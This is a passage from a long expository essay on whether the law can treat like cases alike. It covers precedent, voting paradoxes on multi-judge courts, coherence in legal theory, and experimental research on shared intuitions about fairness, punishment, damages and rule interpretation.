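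The guarantee also depends on what counts as a factor. Jack escaped Jo's precedent by pointing to homework, which was a relevant difference. If he could also point to irrelevant differences, such as the fact that it was raining, no precedent would ever bind him. The model takes the list of factors as given, so a court using it still has to decide which similarities and differences matter.

The test for reversals is also weak because it compares only two reasons at a time. Another family might rank age above dinner, dinner above chores, chores above homework, and homework above age. No decision reverses any other, but nobody could rank all four reasons by importance. The family's precedents are consistent in Horty's sense, but they form a circle, like the library's loan periods.

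Finally, the proof assumes that the existing precedents are consistent, and real ones may not be. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example of two disputes in which the first plaintiff won and the second lost, although the second had a stronger case, with more factors in favour and fewer against. When a third dispute arises, the first precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant.

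Courts can often deal with conflicting precedents by asking who made each decision and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) includes both factors in a formal model. If a lower court overlooked a precedent that it had to follow, its decision is *per incuriam* (made through lack of care), and later courts can discard it. In an earlier model, one such mistake was enough to stop the precedents from forcing any decision. The newer model is closer to what lawyers do, but it does not help when two careful decisions by courts of equal standing conflict.

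### When several judges vote

So far this section has treated each court as a single judge. Appeal courts usually have several judges, and such a court can contradict itself even if every judge is consistent. The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, known as the *doctrinal paradox*. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

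| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant wins. If they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. If they vote on all three questions, the court finds that there was a valid contract and a breach but no liability, which contradicts the law it is applying.

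The Supreme Court did something very similar in 1949, in a case about whether federal courts could hear a suit between a resident of the District of Columbia and a citizen of a state. Easterbrook (1982), in *Ways of Criticizing the Court*, counts the votes on two possible grounds for allowing the suit. Seven justices rejected the ground that the District counts as a state, and six rejected the ground that Congress may give federal courts cases beyond those listed in Article III of the Constitution. But two justices accepted the first ground and three accepted the second, so the suit went ahead by five votes to four. Easterbrook asked what precedent would require the next time a District resident sued.

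A better voting method would not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered every method of turning the judgments of two or more people into a single set of judgments. The questions include two separate propositions, such as "there was a valid contract" and "there was a breach", along with "both are true" and "they are not both true". Each person answers every question, never contradicts themselves and accepts whatever follows from their answers. List and Pettit proved that no method can ensure that the group does the same while meeting three conditions:

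- *Universal domain*: the method works for any combination of views that rational people might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the method treats all propositions alike, so the same pattern of votes always gets the same response.

The contract case shows why. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not both" have two votes each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because a court that rejects "not both" has to accept "both", which implies the valid contract it has just rejected. The argument doesn't depend on majorities, so requiring one vote or three instead of two would not help.

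A court can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. The usual proposal is to drop systematicity by voting on each issue and deducing the outcome from those votes. This keeps the court's reasoning consistent, but it can produce a result that none of the members wants. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each claim, so the group has to make the sacrifice. People may also disagree about which issues count as premises.

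Dropping anonymity would let a presiding judge settle the matter, but the others would lose their equal vote. Universal domain would not matter if the judges always agreed closely enough. If an odd number of judges can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all at one end, majority voting gives the views of the judge in the middle. The three contract judges cannot be arranged this way, and no court can count on having members who can.

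The court could instead leave some questions unanswered. With three propositions, it would avoid contradiction by accepting only those that more than two-thirds of the judges support, which means at least seven out of nine. That might suit a committee that can put off a decision, but a court has to tell the parties who won.

### Arrow's theorem and the Supreme Court

Easterbrook thought courts faced a broader problem of the same kind. The American constitution forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion", and he imagined nine justices who held three different views of that clause. On the absolutist view, it forbids all public aid to religion. On the neutral view, it allows laws that treat religious and other groups alike. On the balancing view, the court must weigh a law's purpose, its effect on religion and how far it entangles the state with religion.

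| | Three justices | Three others | The remaining three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading | Absolutism | Balancing | Neutrality |
| Second best | Neutrality | Absolutism | Balancing |
| Worst | Balancing | Neutrality | Absolutism |

Six justices prefer absolutism to neutrality, six prefer neutrality to balancing, and six prefer balancing to absolutism. A majority therefore prefers another reading to whichever one the court adopts.

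If the justices follow precedent, they will stop cycling among the three readings, but the result will depend on chance, because the winner is always the reading left out of the first case. Suppose the lawyers in that case argue only for absolutism and neutrality. Absolutism wins, and precedent then rules out neutrality. In the next case somebody proposes balancing, which beats absolutism and becomes the law, although six of the nine justices think neutrality is better than balancing. If the first case had been between neutrality and balancing, absolutism would have become the law.

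The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no voting system can rule out this kind of trouble. In Easterbrook's version, Arrow's theorem is that no system can meet all of these conditions at once:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- No single person always gets their way.
- There are at least three options, and voters may rank them in any order.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people compare those two.
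- If the group prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

Easterbrook argued that the Supreme Court does and should meet the first four conditions, so it cannot be sure of meeting the last. He concluded that inconsistency was "inevitable" and that criticising the Court as an institution for it was pointless.

This goes too far, because Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can avoid circles for every possible set of rankings, but not how often the rankings that produce them occur. If the justices who favour neutrality had ranked absolutism second, absolutism would have beaten both its rivals, so there would have been no circle. Easterbrook did give reasons to expect circles: presidents appoint justices with different outlooks, and many disputes involve several questions at once. In antitrust cases, for example, justices disagree about both whether to use strict rules and whether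 only economic efficiency matters. He also accepted that the theorem is no excuse when there are only two possible positions.

Horty's proof gives a further reason for doubt. If the existing precedents are consistent, justices can keep them consistent, however much they disagree, by voting only for outcomes that reverse no ranking and by agreeing on a reason. But as Easterbrook described, the law will then depend partly on which case came first, and the court may have to accept law that most of its justices think is wrong.

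Easterbrook thought that critics could still demand consistency from each justice. That demand is reasonable, but meeting it may not make the court more consistent. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* proves that, under Arrow's standard assumptions, no voting rule guarantees that a group's preferences become more rational when its members' preferences do. Moving decisions from legislatures to courts does not avoid the problem either. Waldron points out in *Five to Four* that critics of majority rule in legislatures sometimes cite Arrow's paradox, and that if they are right, the paradox may also apply to appeal courts, which also decide by majority.

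### Should the law speak with one voice?

A body of law can be free of contradictions and still look odd as a whole. The German Constitutional Court held in one case that the state must subsidise academic research, and in another that it must not subsidise political parties. Each time it relied on a clause declaring the activity "free". According to Easterbrook, "free" meant free of charge to the researcher in the first case and free of government control in the second, and the court did not try to reconcile them. A government can obey both decisions, so they are consistent, but they may not be coherent.

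Ratti and Rodríguez (2015), in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, separate coherence from both consistency and completeness. They give it three functions: simplification, integration and defeasance. Lawyers who want more coherent law may restate many rules as a few, fill gaps using the surrounding rules, or make exceptions to rules that do not fit.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made coherence a political ideal, which he called *integrity*, in *Law's Empire* (1986). He said it requires the state to speak with one voice to all its citizens. To argue for it, he imagined a country divided over abortion, whose parliament compromises by making abortion a crime for women born in even years and legal for women born in odd years. This might seem a fair way to share power, since each side gets half of what it wants. Each side could also prefer the compromise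 to total defeat, since it prevents some of what that side considers unjust. But almost everyone would reject it. Dworkin thought this showed that we value integrity in addition to justice and fairness, because no single set of principles could justify treating the two groups of women differently.

Dworkin argued that judges should read past statutes and decisions, as far as possible, as if one author had written them all. They should find the principles that best fit and justify this record, and apply them to the new case. Easterbrook objected that this sort of theory assumes the earlier decisions can be made to fit together, which Arrow's theorem gives us reason to doubt. Dworkin's theory partly answers this objection by letting judges reject some past decisions as mistakes. But two conscientious judges might reject different decisions, and their readings of the law would then conflict.

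The abortion example may also prove less than Dworkin thought. A woman's year of birth has nothing to do with any argument for or against abortion, so we can object to the statute simply because it treats like cases differently. Many countries compromise differently, by allowing abortion only up to a certain week of pregnancy. People on both sides dislike these laws, but they seldom complain that the laws are inconsistent in principle.

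Raz doubted that coherence across the whole of the law was valuable in itself, though he saw more point in it within a particular doctrine. In *The Relevance of Coherence* (1992), he argued that law is untidy because it is the product of politics, made by different people at different times for different purposes, and that there is nothing wrong with this in a country with a decent constitution. If one parliament protects tenants against eviction and the next, with a different majority, lets landlords raise rents freely, there may be no single view of housing that justifies both statutes. A judge who interpreted one of them away to make the law more coherent would take from some voters what they had won in an election.

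## Do people share a sense of fairness, and is it consistent?

Where statutes and precedents leave a choice open, judges and officials often do what seems fair to them. They would still treat like cases alike if they all shared a sense of fairness and it gave each of them consistent answers. Psychologists, anthropologists and lawyers have looked for evidence on both points.

### How a sense of fairness could have evolved

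People sometimes give up food or money to be fair, even to strangers. This is puzzling because natural selection tends to eliminate animals that give away what they need. Researchers have offered three main explanations.

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that helping others can benefit the helper if they are likely to help in return. Suppose that the helper gives up one unit of food and the other person gains three. If you never return my help, you gain three units once, and then I stop helping you. If we keep helping each other, we each gain two units every round. You will do better by returning my help as long as the chance of our meeting again after each round is more than one in three, which is the amount the helper gives up divided by the amount the other person gains. *Reciprocity* of this kind can explain why people resent cheats. It is less useful for explaining what counts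 as a fair share, because two partners might also keep up an arrangement in which one always gets more, provided that both do better than they would alone.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that *partner choice* fills this gap. Suppose two equally good hunters catch ten kilos of meat together and one insists on keeping eight. The other will leave and hunt with somebody more generous. A hunter who always settles for two kilos will always find partners but will go hungry. Over many generations, this competition favours people who share gains in proportion to each person's contribution. It also favours people who really care about fairness, because a partner who is fair only when others are watching will eventually get caught. The argument works less well where people cannot leave a bad partner, as with a serf tied to a lord's land.

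The third explanation is that bystanders punish unfairness. In an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, one player divided some money with a second player, who had no say. A third player, who had nothing to gain, could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. About 60% of these observers paid to do so when the first player gave away less than half. If enough people behave like this, cheating no longer benefits the cheater, even when the victim is a stranger. But punishing is a sacrifice that benefits others, so it also needs explaining. Some researchers think that groups with more punishers outcompeted groups with fewer.

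All three explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about how much ideas of fairness should vary. Partner choice should push people towards proportional sharing wherever they are free to choose partners. Punishment can enforce almost any norm, including norms about clothes or food, so groups that rely on it could end up with very different ideas of what is fair. Groups may also disagree about punishment itself. In *Cultural universals and cultural differences in metanorms about peer punishment*, students in eight countries watched an animation in which someone took too much from a shared resource and was punished for it. In every country, they thought punishment by the whole group was more appropriate than punishment by one person. But students in Japan and three Western countries took a fairly negative view of the punishers, while those in Pakistan, the United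 Arab Emirates, Russia and China were more neutral.

### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence about how ideas of fairness vary comes from the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, who can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But university students in rich countries usually offer between 40% and 50%, and they often refuse offers below 20%.

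The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers play the game for a day's wages or more. In every society, people played as if they cared about more than money. But average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. Some of the Au and Gnau people of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts you in the giver's debt. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on working with people outside the family. Differences between individuals in age, sex or wealth explained very little.

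These results count against the idea that everyone has the same fair split in mind, but they do not rule out a shared principle, because players may disagree about what kind of situation the game resembles. Baumard, André and Sperber pointed out that people may make different offers if some see the money as a joint catch and others see it as the proposer's own property. There is some evidence that players look for such parallels. When the Orma herders of Kenya heard the rules of a related game, in which people contribute to a common pot, they named it after the collections their villages hold to pay for schools.

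This may save the theory, but it would do little to make legal decisions consistent. Two officials who both believe in sharing according to contribution will still decide differently if one thinks a divorcing couple earned their house together and the other thinks it belongs to whoever paid the mortgage.

### Guessing the penalties in ancient laws

The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick looked for a shared sense of justice in criminal law. Earlier studies had found that ordinary people rank crimes in much the same order as the law does. But the people and the laws in those studies came from modern societies in close contact with each other, so the participants might have learned their rankings from the laws around them.

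In a 2020 study, Sznycer and Patrick used two ancient legal codes that their participants were very unlikely to know, the Laws of Eshnunna from Mesopotamia, which are about 3,800 years old, and the Tang Code from China, which is about 1,400 years old. They added Pennsylvania's modern criminal code for comparison. According to the University of Central Florida, people in the United States and India read offences from one of the three codes without seeing the penalties. The offences included failing to control an ox that then gored someone. Some participants set a fine for each offence and others set a prison term. Other groups judged how wrong the offence was or how much shame it would bring.

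In all three codes, offences that participants thought more serious tended to carry heavier penalties. For example, participants agreed with the Tang lawmakers that beating someone to death in a fight was worse than gambling. One exception was a master's killing of an innocent slave, which participants thought was one of the more serious offences. The Tang Code punished it with one year of penal labour, and the master could pay a fine instead. In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick suggest that the mind combines universal principles with settings that adjust to local conditions.

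That might be true, but it is hard to test. Unless we know in advance which offences should match, we can count every match between the participants and an ancient code as evidence for the principles and explain every mismatch as a local setting. *The evolution of morality and its rollback* gives a simpler explanation for the matches, which is that societies may have similar laws because people in each of them thought those laws were a good idea, and the same law can be a good idea in many places. For example, any town with many oxen has an obvious reason to make owners control them.

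Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) later applied the same approach to injuries in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*. They collected the sums that five legal codes award for the loss of different body parts. Three of the codes were modern workers' compensation laws, from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The others were the law of King Æthelberht of Kent, from about the year 600, and the law of the Baltic island of Gotland, from about 1220. The participants were 614 people in the United States and India with no college training in law or medicine.

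Each participant answered one of seven questions about each of more than 30 losses, such as a foot, a canine tooth, all ten toes or the hearing in one ear. Some rated how hard it would be to function after the loss, while others rated how angry they would be with an acquaintance who had recklessly caused it. Another group imagined being lawmakers and set the compensation for a worker who suffered it.

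The answers agreed closely. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation between the seven sets of ratings was 0.95 in the United States and 0.80 in India. Between the two countries it was 0.86. The ratings also tracked the payments set by Indiana law, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 for the American participants and 0.65 to 0.90 for the Indian ones, depending on the question. Results for the Korean and Emirati codes were similar, and ratings also rose with the sums in both medieval codes.

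So a lawmaker who set higher compensation for a finger than for an eye would surprise people almost anywhere. But bodily injury is probably the easiest subject to agree on. A hand is about as useful in modern Korea as it was in medieval Kent, and people don't need a special instinct for law to know that they would miss both hands more than one tooth. There is no reason to expect the same agreement about debt or blasphemy. A correlation also shows only that people and legal codes rank losses similarly. Two countries could rank them identically, and one could still award ten times as much for a hand as the other.

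### What people think a law has to be like

People might disagree about what the law should forbid but agree on what makes something a law at all. Lon Fuller, who imagined the truck in the park, told a story about a king called Rex who repeatedly fails to make law. In one attempt, Rex keeps his rules secret, so his subjects cannot follow them. Fuller drew eight principles from Rex's failures, including that laws must be public and clear, must not change constantly, and must not punish acts that were legal when people did them.

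In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues asked 3,054 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, Cambodia, Germany, India and Poland, about the eight principles. They asked half whether there *are* laws that violate each principle, and the other half whether there *could* be. Anything that exists must be possible, so the second group should have said yes at least as often as the first.

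The opposite happened in every country and for every principle. The estimated probability of upholding a principle was 0.81 among people considering what laws could be like and 0.54 among people considering what laws are like. For example, people tended to say that there could not be a retroactive law, although many people knew that some exist. The gap was small in India and the United Kingdom and large in Brazil and Poland. Both lawyers and laypeople showed it.

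It's unclear how much this tells us about the concept of law. People who considered what laws could be like said afterwards that they had been thinking partly about what a law must be and partly about what laws *should* be. They may have meant only that retroactive laws are bad, much as a parent says "you can't hit your sister" to a child who has just done it. Still, if people widely share an ideal of public and intelligible law, that would be worth knowing.

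An earlier American study found that the contradiction disappeared when people considered both questions together. They then said that laws usually follow the principles but could violate them. Their separate judgments had looked reasonable until they compared them, as also happens with judgments about punishment.

### Agreement about which crimes?

The law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban found some of the strongest evidence that people agree about punishment. They asked people to rank 24 short crime stories by how much blame the offender deserved, and the rankings were very similar across income, education, race, religion and politics. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, call these shared intuitions the "core", which covers physical harm, theft and cheating in exchanges. People agreed less about drunk driving, drugs, prostitution,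 abortion and date rape.

Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Intuitions of Punishment*, think the core probably comes from learning mechanisms that evolved for the purpose. They compare morality to language. Children need to hear other people talk before they can speak, and they grow up speaking different languages, but on this view they also need a part of the mind that specialises in learning language. Similarly, an evolved moral sense would depend on upbringing and could vary from place to place. (Whether an evolved origin would give us any reason to distrust such intuitions is a separate question.)

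In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism* (2010), the law professors Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman called this position "punishment naturalism" and argued that it ignored evidence of deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Almost everyone condemns murder, but Americans disagree bitterly about whether it is murder when a battered woman kills her husband in his sleep, or when a man kills an attacker he could have run away from. They also disagree about whether a male student who continues having sex with a woman after she repeatedly objects is a rapist, and whether sharing songs online is theft.

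Robinson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people agree about such cases. They had based their 24 stories only on principles they already knew almost everyone accepted, such as that hurting people is worse than damaging property. In one story, a thief steals a clock radio from a car. If he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father instead, they said, people would have agreed less about how bad the theft was.

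Braman, Kahan and Hoffman argue in their reply, *A Core of Agreement* (2010), that if the researchers left out every feature people argue about, they were bound to find agreement, and their results could not show how people will judge real crimes that have those features. This seems right, and it matters for the law because defendants in contested murder trials usually argue that what they did was not murder, rather than that murder is acceptable. Braman and colleagues also cite research showing that people's values affect what they think happened, including who caused a harm and whether anyone intended it, so jurors who agree on the principle may still disagree about the verdict.

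Jones and Kurzban objected that their critics' theory predicted only that people would sometimes agree and sometimes not, which no evidence could refute. The objection is fair, but the critics do not need a complete theory to show that the core of agreement is small. The two sides were closer than they sounded, since neither thought that genes fixed morality and both accepted that people disagree about many crimes.

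Some of the core principles may not be universal either, such as the principle that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it by accident. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes societies in which a family may take revenge for a killing even if it was an accident or self-defence. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and his colleagues compared ten societies in 2016. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave a lot of weight to intentions, while herders in Namibia and villagers in Fiji judged most deliberate and accidental harms about equally bad.

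Dan Sperber doubts that these ratings mean the same thing everywhere. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, he notes that words like "bad" and "on purpose" may not have exact equivalents in other languages. He adds that the Fijians judged everything mildly, rather than condemning accidents as harshly as other people condemn crimes. That is a reason to be careful with the ratings, but the evidence from customs of revenge and compensation does not depend on them. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of the evidence, *Mental states*, that the weight people give to an offender's state of mind varies between cultures and also depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment.

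### From outrage to dollars

People who agree about how bad an offence is must still turn that judgment into a sentence or a sum of money. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the law professor Cass Sunstein and the decision researcher David Schkade studied this step using *punitive damages*, which American juries can award on top of compensation to punish a defendant.

*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a study in which researchers gave jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, 28 scenarios where a company's product had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, another rated how severely to punish it, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. People agreed closely on the first two scales. The researchers also used a computer to combine individual answers into imaginary juries of six or twelve, including juries of only men, only women,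 only rich people or only poor people. Sunstein reports that one jury's ratings predicted those of other juries well, whatever their make-up.

The dollar awards were erratic. A jury that rated a company's conduct at four out of six might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. This was not because rich and poor people, or any other groups, wanted different amounts. According to Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, a simple formula predicted the awards quite accurately:

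> punitive damages = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor

People broadly share the first two terms, but the *translation factor*, which converts the wish to punish into dollars, is largely arbitrary. Psychologists had seen the same problem in experiments on brightness and loudness. When people can use any numbers to describe two lights, one person may say 10 and 2 while another says 40 and 8. Both think the first light is five times as bright, but they are using different units. They agree much better if the experimenter first gives them a *modulus*, a reference light with a number attached. Jurors have no reference case, so they tend to rely on whatever figures are at hand, such as the sum the plaintiff asks for.

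Suppose one jury scores a case at 20 (outrageousness times severity) and multiplies that by $50,000 to set the award, while another scores a different case at 10 and multiplies by $500,000. The first jury will award $1 million and the second $5 million. The jurors might all agree that the first case was twice as bad, but the law would still have treated the two defendants inconsistently.

Some of the variation is reasonable. People award more against larger companies, for example, presumably because it takes a larger fine to hurt them. Discussion did not remove the rest of the variation in a further study, in which about 3,000 people gave their own judgments and then deliberated in juries of six. Different juries considering the same case still sometimes reached awards that differed by a factor of 100. Deliberation also raised the awards. In the case of a man who nearly drowned because of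 a badly built yacht, the median individual wanted $450,000 and the median jury awarded $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the sum its most severe member had wanted beforehand. One jury whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $15 million.

### Eagles and cabins

Better units would not fix everything, because people's sense of how bad an offence is also shifts. Most people say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, although any cabin is bigger than any eagle. Without noticing, they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge offences in the same way. Someone thinking about a serious fraud compares it with other frauds and finds it terrible, without considering that fraud in general seems less bad than maiming people.

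They tested this with 1,035 people in Travis County. Everyone first judged one legal case on its own. It involved either a physical injury, such as a child who went to hospital because a childproof cap had failed, or a financial loss, such as a company that sold repainted cars as new. Participants then read a case of the other kind, said which defendant deserved more punishment, and judged the second case on the same scale. Every defendant had profits of about $150 million a year, and every plaintiff had already won $500,000 in compensation.

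The median award, averaged over three injury cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they had just compared it with a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. People who rated the severity of punishment showed the same pattern, so the shift was not limited to dollar amounts. It also appeared when participants said how much they would pay towards public causes. For example, they offered more to a programme for detecting skin cancer in farm workers if they had just been thinking about dolphins or coral reefs.

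A shift like this can reverse the order of two cases. Suppose a fraud attracts an award of $1.5 million whether it is judged alone or alongside the injury. Separate juries would punish the fraud more than the injury, but a jury that saw both would punish the injury more. American juries see one case at a time, and lawyers may not tell them about awards in other cases. The researchers thought American law therefore punished financial wrongs too heavily compared with injuries.

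Something similar may happen when legislatures and agencies set fines. Each tends to put the offences it deals with in a sensible order without checking the fines for anything else. Suppose that federal law sets a maximum fine of $20,000 for injuring a protected bird and $10,000 for exposing workers to danger. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, pointed out that the difference need not be a mistake, because states may add their own fines for endangering workers, or inspectors may catch employers more often than poachers. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, accepted this but doubted that anyone had set the fines with these factors in mind.

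There is also some evidence from real trials. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the statistician Martin Wells reasoned that this problem should affect judges less than juries, because judges see many kinds of case. The data fitted that prediction. Relative to the compensation in the same case, juries' punitive awards were about as large for injuries as for other harms, while judges' punitive awards were much larger for injuries. This support is only indirect, since nobody had shown that judges were comparing categories.

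The same three researchers thought that the system worked fairly well. The compensation in a case explained 46% or 47% of the variation in punitive awards, and they argued that a legal system full of incoherent judgments would be close to collapse. Sunstein and colleagues replied that the figure was based on the logarithms of the awards, which turn $10,000 and $1 million into 4 and 6, while defendants pay in dollars. They added that awards could be predictable and still incoherent. Compensation is usually higher for fraud than for injury, so juries that base punitive damages on compensation will predictably punish fraud more. As for collapse, they doubted that anyone would care if a presidential candidate made a dramatic speech about punitive damages being too low in some categories compared with others.

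### Which judgment should we trust?

Sunstein and colleagues assumed that people judge better with a global perspective. In a commentary on their article, Mark Kelman, the critic who thought that even easy cases were indeterminate, questioned how much coherence matters and argued that in many cases people may judge better without one.

How serious a case seems depends on what it is compared with. An injured driver's case looks grave beside a fraud, but it might look minor beside a massacre, and neither comparison is obviously the right one. Kelman had found, in experiments with Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky, that mock jurors were more likely to choose a verdict if a more extreme option made it look like a compromise. Sunstein and colleagues rejected the idea of showing juries cases from other categories, partly because a lawyer could pick a category that would push the award up or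 down.

Their own results give some support to Kelman. The comparison raised awards for injuries sharply but hardly lowered awards for financial losses. They explained this by a known effect in which two things seem further apart when people compare the more prominent one with the less prominent one than when they do the reverse. The people who gave the higher awards for injuries had read a financial case first and then compared the injury with it. If that explanation is right, some of the rise from $1 million to $2.25 million came from the order in which people read the cases and may not reflect a wiser view of injuries.

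Seeing more may not lead people to a single answer. Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, asked 201 people about two companies that had evaded tax. Half read the fines in euros, and half read the same fines in days of profit.

| | Fine in euros | The same fine in days of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, which makes €1,500 a day | €75,000 | 50 days |
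| Company B, which makes €1,000 a day | €55,000 | 55 days |

People who saw euros tended to think the fines were unfair to Company A, and people who saw days tended to think they were unfair to Company B. In a later experiment about bonuses expressed in points or money, showing some participants both units reduced the effect but did not remove it. More information probably cannot settle the matter. Unless two companies make the same profit, their fines cannot be equal in both euros and days, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality counts.

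Sunstein and colleagues replied that Kelman's arguments did not really dispute their claims and that the two sides were closer than his commentary suggested. They had already said that coherence was not enough for good law and that an incoherent set of awards could be better than a coherent but biased one. They had even doubted whether people have a consistent set of moral intuitions to discover. They wanted to correct the worst anomalies.

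This position is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the comparative judgment is automatically right. The experiment still creates a problem for anyone who prefers the isolated judgment. An injured child's award should not more than double because the jurors happened to think about repainted cars first. If $1 million is the right amount, Kelman's supporters need a reason for it beyond its being the first figure people thought of.

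Sunstein returned to the subject in 2024, after Kahneman's death. He now describes outrage as a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that replaces a harder calculation. He still thinks it produces patterns that people would reject if they saw them, but he puts more weight on its failure to consider deterrence. Economists often argue that penalties should be higher for offences that are hard to detect. If only half of the companies that cause a harm have to pay for it, the ones that do should pay double. In one experiment, Sunstein and his colleagues varied the chance of detection and found that it made no difference to the punitive damages people chose. In another, a strong majority rejected decisions to reduce penalties for offences that were likely to be detected. Sunstein concludes that a justice system that depends on ordinary people's intuitions will make "serious and systematic errors" from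 a utilitarian point of view.

People who punish according to outrage are making a mistake only if the purpose of punishment is to deter. Most participants seem to have thought its purpose was to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and that two companies that did the same thing should pay the same. The experiments do not show that they were confused, though economists might persuade them to change their minds.

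The scatter in the dollar awards is easier to condemn, because no theory of punishment justifies it, and it may also be easier to reduce. Sunstein notes that people agree much better once they have a modulus, a reference case with a set value, so a legislature could give juries and judges a few such cases with sums or sentences attached. But whoever chose the cases would have to decide how large the award for a fraud should be compared with the award for a broken leg. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court, once suggested asking your friends to rank every crime by how much punishment it deserves, and he was sure that their lists would not match.

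## When the letter of a rule seems unfair, what do people do, and what should they do?

Irish law requires citizenship applicants to have a year of "continuous residence" immediately before they apply. In 2019 the High Court ruled against Roderick Jones, an Australian applicant. Relying on the Oxford English Dictionary, it held that the year must be unbroken, so even a day trip abroad would disqualify him. The Court of Appeal called this reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel abroad. The High Court's approach is an example of *textualism*, interpreting a rule by its words, while the Court of Appeal's is closer to *purposivism*, interpreting a rule by its purpose.

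Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues describe the case in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023) and point out that judges who depart from the words seldom explain exactly why. The judges may be deferring to the legislature's purpose, or may simply think the literal result is unreasonable. When Hart and Fuller argued about vehicles in the park, they appealed to intuitions they supposed other people shared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *Experimental Jurisprudence*. Researchers have since asked several thousand people about their intuitions.

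### New shoes and muddy feet

Most of the experiments use the same design. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) illustrates it with a rule against wearing shoes in an apartment, which the owner made to keep the floor clean. Four visitors arrive.

| | Would dirty the floor | Would not dirty the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing shoes | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| Barefoot | Muddy feet | Clean feet |

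Textualists and purposivists agree about the boots and the clean feet. They disagree about the new shoes, which violate the rule's text but not its purpose, and about the muddy feet, which do the opposite.

In 2020 researchers tested several such rules, including the one about vehicles, on mostly Brazilian volunteers. In an experiment with 200 people, the estimated probability that a participant would find a violation was 62% when someone broke only the wording of a rule and 22% when someone defeated only its purpose. The wording therefore influenced judgments more than the purpose did, but it did not fully determine them. When the researchers asked about a restaurant that banned dogs because they annoyed customers, 48% of participants said that a guide dog broke the rule.

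The preference for the words of a rule over its purpose depended on whether the survey also asked about blame. In a further experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When the survey did not ask about blame, the average rating was about 3.5 for both breaches of the words and breaches of the purpose. When it also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the average rose to 4.6 for breaches of the words and stayed about the same for breaches of the purpose.

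One explanation is that people think a rule includes its purpose, but leave the purpose out if they have already dealt with it in another answer. Another is that people think a rule consists only of its words, but will say that someone broke it if they have no other way to express disapproval. The results fit both explanations. Either way, an official whose form has only the question "Did this person break the rule?" may answer it differently from one whose form also has a box for blame.

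### Purpose or morality?

Flanagan and colleagues tried to separate respect for a rule's purpose from moral judgment by inventing rules with bad purposes. They gave 127 Irish law students stories, including one about a king who sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Some students read that he wanted to make the roads safer, and others that he wanted to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Someone then defeats the rule's purpose without violating its wording.

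The students' ratings depended on whether the lawmaker's purpose was good, which should not have mattered if they were deferring to the lawmaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, defeating a good purpose raised the average rating from 1.6 to 4.0, while defeating a bad one raised it only from 1.8 to 2.3. People apparently follow a lawmaker's purpose when they approve of it. This is awkward for purposivists who say they only carry out the legislature's wishes.

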